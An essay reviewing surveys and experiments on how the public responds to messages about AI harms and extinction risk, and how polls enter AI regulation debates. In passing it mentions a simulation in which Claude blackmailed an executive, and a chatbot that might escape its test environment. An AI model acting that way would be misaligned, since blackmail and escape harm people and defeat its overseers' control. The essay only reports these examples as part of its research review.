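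More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signing is much better evidence of action than choosing between messages, although it takes very little effort during a survey. The essay reports this figure only for the whole sample, and its comparison between harms rests on the index. If readers of the extinction text signed about as often as everyone else, that text's low score would reflect what people said about themselves more than what they did.

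Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people in the trial acted. People can't be randomly assigned to be angry about AI, so the link may reflect something else, such as a general interest in politics. Harms happening now moved people more than future harms. Concern for others also moved them, especially concern for those they felt responsible for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond only to dangers that affect their own lives.

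News may also have affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in the written comments during the week when publicity peaked over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people had used to make fake nude images. A trial in another month might have produced a different order. Social Change Lab also works on climate campaigns and has taken money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so a sceptic might question a result that puts the environment first, though preregistration leaves less room for such bias.

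### Sixteen concerns as a check

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a third and independent study from October 2025, surveyed 403 US adults for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Jobs ranked fourth, superintelligence 13th, and relationships with AI 15th, ahead only of suffering by AI systems.

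| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues: place among 6 themes | Social Change Lab: score out of 100 | Travis M.: place among 16 concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | not tested | 100 | not asked |
| Jobs | 1st | 58 | 4th |
| Children | 2nd | – | not asked |
| Weapons | 3rd (mass destruction) | – | 6th (autonomous drones) |
| Inequality | 4th or 5th | – | 11th |
| Relationships | not tested | 38 | 15th |
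| Extinction or superintelligence | 6th | 14 | 13th |

The two American studies ranked their four shared subjects in the same order: jobs, weapons, inequality, then extinction or superintelligence. Two random orderings of four subjects would match one time in 24. The match is loose, since one study asked about armed drones and the other about weapons of mass destruction, and many of the confidence intervals in the Clearer Thinking study overlap. But the top three concerns in that study were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, so people did worry less about superintelligence than about misinformation or scams.

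Despite its low rank, superintelligence still averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did everything else except AI suffering. Its definition also called it a "hypothetical scenario", a phrase not used for any of the three leading concerns. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A MaxDiff test can't show this because it makes people choose between them.

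The results agree much less on which harm ranks first, because each study tested a different list of harms. The environment ranked first in the British study, but neither American study included it. Misinformation and scams led the Clearer Thinking ratings, but Trippenbach and colleagues tested no messages about them. Their advice to campaign on relationships looks weak. In their five-country survey, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but relationships ranked below jobs in both of the other studies. A campaign about children would probably work better than one about adults with AI companions.

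Travis M. also found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Like the British result on concern for others, this suggests that people can worry about harms that don't affect them personally. Half the participants read longer descriptions with examples, and the one for superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on earth. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised concern by an average of 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so adding frightening detail may do little to raise concern about any issue.

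### Where everyday harms might lead

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms people already recognise, then using public pressure over them to win rules that also cover catastrophe. In their main example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots leads to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government with these powers could later use them against less visible dangers. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, in which separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause.

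They don't claim that it will happen by itself. Pressure could end in age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, after which the public would lose interest. It could also lead companies to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. Campaigners would therefore have to present each harm as a sign that AI in general needs governing, and keep campaigning after their first success.

Although jobs scored highest, they fit this plan worst. People who fear unemployment may want retraining, a tax on automation or limits on layoffs, and a company could comply with all three while building a system it can't control. Child safety leads more naturally to testing, because parents already expect somebody to test toys and medicines. But a test for one danger won't necessarily reveal another, and a chatbot might pass every check on how it talks to a distressed teenager and still be able to break out of its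 test environment. The regulator could use the same powers for both problems, but somebody would still have to insist on a test for escape.

Campaigns against specific harms have a mixed record so far of leading to broader rules on AI. The essay about the British trial points to the UK's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a girl who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram. The Act created a broad framework, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The law's scope did grow, but only to a neighbouring problem, and the essay calls the step to rules for the most advanced AI unproven. Social Change Lab was more pessimistic in Waging Nonviolence (2025), noting that campaigners had persuaded cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but that such efforts remained local and did not address larger risks.

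An experiment could test the crucial step, which is whether people who are angry about jobs will also demand rules about loss of control. Researchers would give one group a text about jobs, another a text about extinction and a third a text that moves from jobs to extinction. Everyone would then see two real petitions, one for help for displaced workers and one for mandatory tests of whether people can control an AI system. If 25% of one group and 30% of another would sign the second petition, researchers would need about 1,250 people per group to detect the difference four times out of five. The whole experiment would be slightly larger than the British trial.

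### The case for stating the extinction risk directly

Some groups have kept warning the public about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the fellowship behind such training, told Transformer that the danger isn't hard to grasp and that he could explain it to his parents. He thinks experts make it sound difficult because they treat explaining it to ordinary people as a nuisance. If he is right, the 18 messages may have been too short to test extinction fairly, because a single sentence about extinction leaves out every step of the argument, while one about jobs needs no explanation.

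Critics reply that direct warnings have had years to work. The essay on the British trial notes that the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. The essay also says that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes those figures to the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe such concern as steady at around 60%, so the claim that warnings are backfiring needs better support.

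Other critics dislike the idea of a mass movement altogether. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will eventually drop extinction, the concern it was meant to address. Demands that attract supporters, such as a halt to data centres, don't always make good policy. Leicht thinks that advocates' main assets are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the UK's AI Security Institute among the successes of quiet work with officials.

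Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that turn out the most people will shape the result. He thinks the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres all come from a few unaccountable people gathering enormous power, and that those who fear extinction are describing the same underlying problem. John Sherman, whose main worry is extinction, says that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". But people who agree on the problem could still want different policies. For example, breaking up a powerful AI company would please many of McCoy's allies, but it might leave several smaller companies racing to build the same system.

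Campaigners who focus on other harms when their main concern is extinction also risk looking dishonest. If a group recruits parents to protect children from chatbots and they later learn that its founders mostly worry about superintelligence, some will feel used. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a related complaint that the field's fundraising and back-room deals make it hard for outsiders to know whether to trust its stated motives. Campaigning openly on extinction can also put people off. One reader of the essay wrote that the arguments for extinction risk are wrong, and that they would never join a movement devoted only to extinction but would join one about harms that are already visible.

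Even a perfect measure of willingness to act wouldn't show what people believe. Someone could read about extinction, become convinced that it is likely and do nothing, because no petition seems equal to the problem. Sherman thinks this is the real obstacle, and that campaigners need to persuade people that they can make a difference more than that superintelligence is bad. A belief that produces no action today might still matter after an accident, when people are looking for an explanation. (Experiments have measured what such arguments do to belief, and in one set they increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.)

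A campaign that selects messages for the anger they produce should also consider how people might act on that anger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk. One case can't show that talk of extinction causes violence, and the first Transformer article argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do.

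The choice of opening may also depend on how much a campaign asks for. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty if it made this its top priority. Worry about jobs might make AI a higher priority for voters, but it wouldn't give a government much reason to stop that race in particular. The audience matters too. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI talked to members of the UK Parliament about catastrophic risk, and more than a hundred of them publicly backed AI safety measures. Legislators can listen for half an hour and ask questions, unlike respondents choosing between four short messages on a screen.

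## Experiments on what arguments about extinction do to readers

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would move Americans to act, and existential risk came last. Other researchers have measured how the subject affects beliefs by asking people for their views after giving them headlines, articles or a public talk about it. People usually became more worried about a catastrophe, by roughly 6% to 10% of the answer scale. In the largest set of experiments, the warnings didn't consistently make people less worried about the harms AI already causes, though critics had feared they would.

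### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. By then the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Critics argue that attention is scarce, so a minister who spends the morning on superintelligence has less time for biased software, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some add that this distraction benefits the companies selling the software. FrameWorks wanted to calm fears of a takeover for a similar reason.

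The opposite could also be true. Someone who learns that companies can't fully control their most advanced systems may become more suspicious of programs that screen job applicants.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

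Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The p-values here are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

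| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
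| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms were also increases, but only one was clearly more than chance.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result only just misses the usual threshold, and it is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The third experiment was larger and didn't repeat it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate 0.755 standard errors from zero, which gives

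standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% range ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to +0.40.

A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. The headlines may still distract readers slightly, but the third experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely.

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd, because anyone who took the question literally should presumably have given human extinction a 10 and biased hiring software less. Some people may have given extinction a lower score because they didn't believe in it, even though they were asked to suppose that it had happened. Hoes and Gilardi separated the three measures because they had already found that their first one, capability, might mix likelihood with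 impact.

Rating scales are also a weak test of whether arguments about extinction distract people from other harms. Participants can give every harm a 9, but a newspaper has to choose which ones to put on its front page. The first two experiments included ranking questions, which force a choice, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

Commentators have made the result sound firmer than it is. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the claim that talk of long-term risks distracts from present problems "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

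### Years of coverage and legislators' time

By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of public warnings about extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen some already. If the earlier coverage had drawn attention away from present harms, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't show it.

Surveys repeated over several years give a rough check. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, found 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in its latest survey, after a summer of news about rogue AI. The latest sample was 300 people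 from Prolific, so the title overstates what the survey shows about the US public, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The trend is stronger evidence, because with 300 people in each of the last two surveys, the margin of error on the ten-point rise would be about 7 points.

Over much of the same period, Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found that a growing share of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. So a present-day worry grew while more people were connecting AI with extinction. The better systems released in those years could have caused both trends, and worry about jobs might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. But if the warnings had seriously distracted the public, worry about jobs would more likely have fallen.

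Experiments on newspaper readers can't test the critics' point about governments. A voter can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget. To test whether extinction crowds out other subjects in these institutions, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings of 2023.

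### Human-like wording and frightening content

Critics also object to writing that a model "thinks" or "decides", because it may lead readers to overestimate what the model can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on American Prolific members between January and May 2026. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Of 900 responses, 815 came from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

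Four of the reading packets were neutral explanations, two of large language models and two of recommendation systems such as Netflix's. One packet on each subject used human-like language and the other did not. In the language model packets, the human-like wording was that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other wording was that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

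A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that one reading session could change anybody's mind. They chose texts about risk because a 2025 experiment with mock news articles, published by Palm and others in *Science Communication*, had suggested that such framing can affect how people see AI. The packet contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

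To weigh the evidence, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = P(data | an effect) / P(data | no effect)

A factor of 10 means the observed answers are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A factor of 1/10 means the reverse, so this method, unlike a p-value, can provide evidence that there is no effect. The researchers treated factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

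Human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of about 4 to 9, and was inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet lowered people's rating of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor 147,324), whereas the rating rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points after the neutral packets.

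Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, but comparing them with readers of the other packets is more informative. On loss of control, the before-and-after analysis was inconclusive, and agreement fell by 0.14 points. However, the statements changed between the two surveys. Participants first judged mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and then much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement also fell in every other group, by 0.29 to 0.41 points among people who had read about language models and by about 0.7 among those who had read about recommendation systems. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet probably did make them more worried about losing control.

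The packet also bears on the distraction hypothesis. An overall measure of whether AI will match or replace human workers didn't change. The share who thought AI would put human experts out of work rose by 9 points, though the evidence for that rise was inconclusive. With only 97 Doomsday readers, these findings add little to Hoes and Gilardi's results, but they are consistent with them.

Wording may matter more for other attitudes, such as trust, which Hou and colleagues didn't measure. In a German experiment with 862 people, readers of a news-style article trusted AI more when the article used machine-like wording. Hou and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict FrameWorks, whose definition told people that AI has no consciousness like a human's. That definition gives readers a new claim about AI to believe, whereas replacing "thinks" with "processes" leaves an article's claims much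 the same.

### Fearful, hopeful and vivid articles

A master's student at Oxford compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk in an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article stopped there, the hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

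The fearful article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. The fearful article increased the share who gave the highest of seven ratings from 2% in the control group to 9%, and cut the share who gave the lowest to a third. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

The articles ranked differently on support for regulation. All three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Its lead was small enough to be chance, however, so the result doesn't show that hope persuades people better than fear. The hopeful article frightened people less, but its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which helps explain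 why it did so well. People who felt afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so appeals to hope and fear don't seem to conflict.

These explanations rest on correlations, so they are less certain than the averages. Also, only one article represented each appeal, so a different hopeful article, perhaps one with a less convincing plan, might have come last.

Vividness may matter as well. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about AI risk. Every story increased concern, but stories about one identifiable victim did so more than stories about statistics. Extinction is hard to write about in this way because it would kill everyone and leave no survivor to describe it.

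Real news items also vary in how much they change people's estimates of the risk. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos and asked before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which called for shutting AI development down, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points. A Fox News article raised it by about 4. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, but another *Time* article also raised the estimate by only about 4 points. Yudkowsky's blunter argument might explain the gap between the two *Time* articles, but so might chance, since only 50 people saw each item.

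Some pilot studies provide even weaker evidence. Wilson surveyed 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, after they had spent about three minutes reading about catastrophic risks, and 79% said they had become more concerned. He had no control group, and asking people to judge their own change of mind encourages polite answers.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the book's case for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

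Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from one range to the next. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

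Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this is 3,734 times as probable under the best-fitting explanation as it would be if rises and falls were equally likely:

0.829²⁹ × 0.171⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The 0.829 is 29/35, so they chose the explanation to fit the data, which exaggerates its advantage over chance. Treating every possible share of rises as equally plausible beforehand brings the ratio down to about 590, which still makes chance a very poor explanation.

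The answers could have changed for reasons other than the argument, though. After an hour with a speaker, people know what he would like them to say, and an anonymous poll only partly removes the pressure to say it. There was no control group, such as an audience at a talk on another subject. Another 40 people answered before the talk but have no matching answer from afterward, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people would be 6.4 × 89/129, or about 4.4 points.

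The audience was also unrepresentative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event raised agreement to 96% and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend a weekday evening talk about human extinction may be unusually open to the idea.

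Newcomers' estimates rose the most. Among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Among the 32 who had known a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. It makes sense that an argument has more effect on people who haven't heard it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might underestimate how much they had known before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

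### How large the effects are and how long they last

The effects are easier to compare as shares of the answer scale. A change of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.28/4, or 7% of its range. The table includes the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people saw one article or video about AI and extinction.

| Study | What people read or heard | What changed | Share of the scale | Compared with |
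|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Five headlines on existential risk | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +7% | A control group |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | The same | The same, on two scales | +3% and +6% | A control group |
| Hou and colleagues | Doomsday packet | View of AI's impact on society | −10% | Earlier answers |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording | View of AI's impact on society | under 1% | The same articles in plainer wording |
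| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Probability of extinction, from 13.5% to 20.3% | +7% | Earlier answers |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +6% | Earlier answers |

An hour with Soares had about the same effect as five headlines, which suggests that a longer argument may not do more. But the Harvard audience started at 50% and had less room to rise, and the scales measure different things. Studies without a control group may also exaggerate the effect, but Hoes and Gilardi had one and found changes of a similar size.

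None of the researchers in the table reports recontacting participants weeks or months later. The Observatory assumed from earlier research that about half of such an effect persists. More recent evidence on persuasion in general suggests that less does. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation in which an AI system or a human had tried to change their opinion. In two of the paper's studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

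Those people had held a conversation, which isn't the same as reading an article or attending a talk. If the effect at Harvard faded at the same rates, the rise of 6.4 points would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.9 points within a year, whereas about 3 points would remain under the Observatory's assumption. People outside experiments keep seeing news about AI, which may renew their fears before they fade. A researcher could test that by sending one group a single article and another group an article every month, then asking both for their views half a year after the last article.

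## How opinion research enters the argument over regulation

A persuasive effect that fades within a year can still matter if an election takes place before then. A poll can also matter without changing any voter's mind, because a legislator who believes that most voters want rules for AI has a reason to vote for such rules.

Accounts of how opinion research influences AI regulation often combine three separate claims: that research changed the words people use about AI, that those words changed public opinion, and that public opinion changed policy. There is good evidence that research changes wording and that wording changes people's answers for a while, but very little that opinion on AI affects national law.

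### How a poll becomes a headline

On 15 September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. The next morning the news site Semafor, which had received the group's poll before other outlets, reported the results. According to Gold, voters in both parties wanted ordinary Americans to decide what happens with AI, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". If the question offered only those two options, the result was predictable, since few people would choose billionaires to decide for them. The result also doesn't show how the public should decide, whether through Congress, a regulator or a referendum.

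Bores quotes polls himself. In *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, Gioino (2026) reports his claim that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI, "and that's across parties". She checked it against the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats but only 53% among Republicans. Bores is right that most people in both parties want more regulation, but a Republican in Congress would find 53% much easier to ignore than 80%.

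Groups on each side write questions and summaries that suit them. The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future*, a briefing that favours light regulation, presents policymakers with a choice between fostering innovation "while addressing targeted risks" and overregulating. It concludes that Americans want protection that doesn't stifle progress, which hardly anyone would dispute. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reports a survey that asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Although the question asked only whether this could happen, which is easy to agree with, just 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

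A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the result. Quinnipiac University, which isn't campaigning for either side, found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Half of the voters in Bores's poll said AI was moving too fast, fewer than the 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll later that month. Sponsors probably influence which questions a pollster asks and which results go in the press release more than they influence whether a majority wants oversight.

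### The AI Policy Institute's eleven questions

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters is a better test than most campaign polls, because the institute asked about oversight in several ways and published the wording. In some questions voters chose between two policies, in others they said whether they supported one proposal, and in three they said whether they agreed with a statement.

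| What voters judged | Format | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Choice | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | Choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | Choice | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Choice | 62% | 24% |
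| Mandatory safety testing before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should ensure that someone addresses the serious risk of losing control | Agree or disagree | 84% | 7% |
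| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |

The three agree/disagree questions produced the three highest figures. People's habit of agreeing with statements probably explains some of this, but the content also matters. None of the statements mentioned a cost or a rival policy. The off switch was also vague. According to the institute's own report, it could mean controls on computer chips, cutting off access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre. A voter who imagines a single shutdown button and one who imagines licences for every advanced chip would both agree. The statement about Congress combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it, so anyone who accepted only one of them could not answer accurately.

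The other eight questions show that the majority for oversight doesn't depend on one convenient wording. Even the least popular proposal won by 59% to 23%. The size of the majority is still unclear, however. The institute describes the questions as eight "framings", but the gap between 59% and 78% partly reflects differences between the policies themselves. National-security testing and mandatory standards, for example, have different supporters. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more favourable to government-led standards (67% to 61%).

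The question behind the 78% also made mandatory standards rather easy to choose. That option promised to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the option for no regulation left users responsible for anything illegal. The institute says it paired each policy with its strongest objection, but an AI company's lobbyist would surely have written a stronger one, such as that regulation could delay a new cancer drug or help a Chinese competitor.

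The poll's most informative questions are about bans. When the choice was between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards. Even if each version went to only half the sample, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points after weighting, so the 19-point fall is too large to be chance.

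These voters could have given both answers without changing their minds. Someone who likes standards best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation but reject it in favor of standards. This helps explain why campaigners can have such different numbers for similar policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports 68% support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. A senator who supports the bill can accurately quote the 68%, and an opponent can accurately quote the 21% who preferred a ban to standards, without either telling colleagues what voters want most.

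The AI Policy Institute overstates its results in places. According to one chart title, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere in the same report 61% of Republicans support government-led standards and 49% support coordinating with allies. A journalist in a hurry is likely to copy the title. The institute is more careful on its website, where it says the size of the majority "depends on the question".

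The poll's results by age also need a second source. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But in Pew's survey of the same month, adults under 30 were more likely to be concerned than those aged 50 to 64. The two pollsters asked different questions of different populations, but the institute also used an opt-in panel, and opt-in samples are least reliable for young adults.

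Voters' views on state regulation of AI may be the most useful result for legislators and the least quoted. Half said states should be able to regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, 20% said states should be able to indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar state regulation. Only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar it, six months after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Voters chose among three policies, so a tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the result.

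### Two British studies with opposite aims

British researchers have drawn opposite lessons from similar opinions. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, had Ipsos survey 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025, using a probability panel. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) report in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. They call this "a serious problem" because people who distrust AI may not use it, and the government's plans for growth depend on people using it. They ask how the government could improve public attitudes and so speed up adoption.

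Gilbert and Zandermann say that AI systems must deserve people's trust and that marketing alone won't work. They want politicians to discuss uses that people care about, such as faster medical appointments, and to test publicly whether those uses work. They also recommend training, closing gaps in the law, and open days at institutions that use AI.

The case for getting more people to use AI rests partly on a correlation. Among weekly users, 26% considered AI a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Weekly users were also about 20 percentage points more likely to see AI as an opportunity after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge this and describe a spiral in which trust and use increase each other. If trust mostly comes first, getting sceptics to use AI will do little to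 increase their trust.

In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) interprets public worry about AI as a call for government action. He wrote the study for the research company Diffusion, which worked with the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults (2,774 after weighting) in November and December 2025. It found that 85% supported stronger laws to make AI safe, which Diffusion calls a mandate, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for the industry. Yet 80% had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI.

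Respondents also heard five recorded messages. As they listened, they moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50, or neutral. They rated each message afterwards.

- *Copyright*, the favourite, scored 75.4 overall. It said that AI companies should need consent and pay for people's work, and called the alternative "robbery".
- *Independent regulator* scored 72.7. It proposed a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.
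- *Workers* scored 72.2. It demanded a say for workers and unions.
- *Innovation and growth* scored 67.1, the lowest overall. It started better than any other message but lost support in some groups once people had time to think.
- *Long-term*, about keeping AI under human control, had the lowest slider score at the end of the recording, 66.1.

Diffusion concludes that a message should name who is responsible, what harm they do and what would fix it, and calls this the strongest predictor of success. That is a reasonable reading of five messages, but the study can't isolate the effect of this structure. The copyright message differed from the others in subject, the party it blamed, remedy and bluntness, and people may just like the idea of paying artists.

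The evidence against the long-term message is also weaker than Diffusion's advice suggests. Diffusion sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI, and the "Alarmed Populists", about a fifth of the public, gave this message 77 after reflection. They gave *innovation and growth* 61. In a separate question, an argument about AI taking over did slightly better among the most populist groups than one about wealth. Frightened people seem quite willing to listen to a warning about control, though they may not respond to it until after the recording ends.

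Diffusion reports that people in its focus groups "actively refused" the framing of AI as an existential threat. It spoke to 48 people in five groups in April 2026, but the three it quotes as evidence were all in the same group. One compared the warnings to the Y2K panic, another called them silly, and a third thought people could just pull the plug. The groups met three months before the Hugging Face incident, which seems to have made catastrophe more believable to the American conservatives in Engagious's groups.

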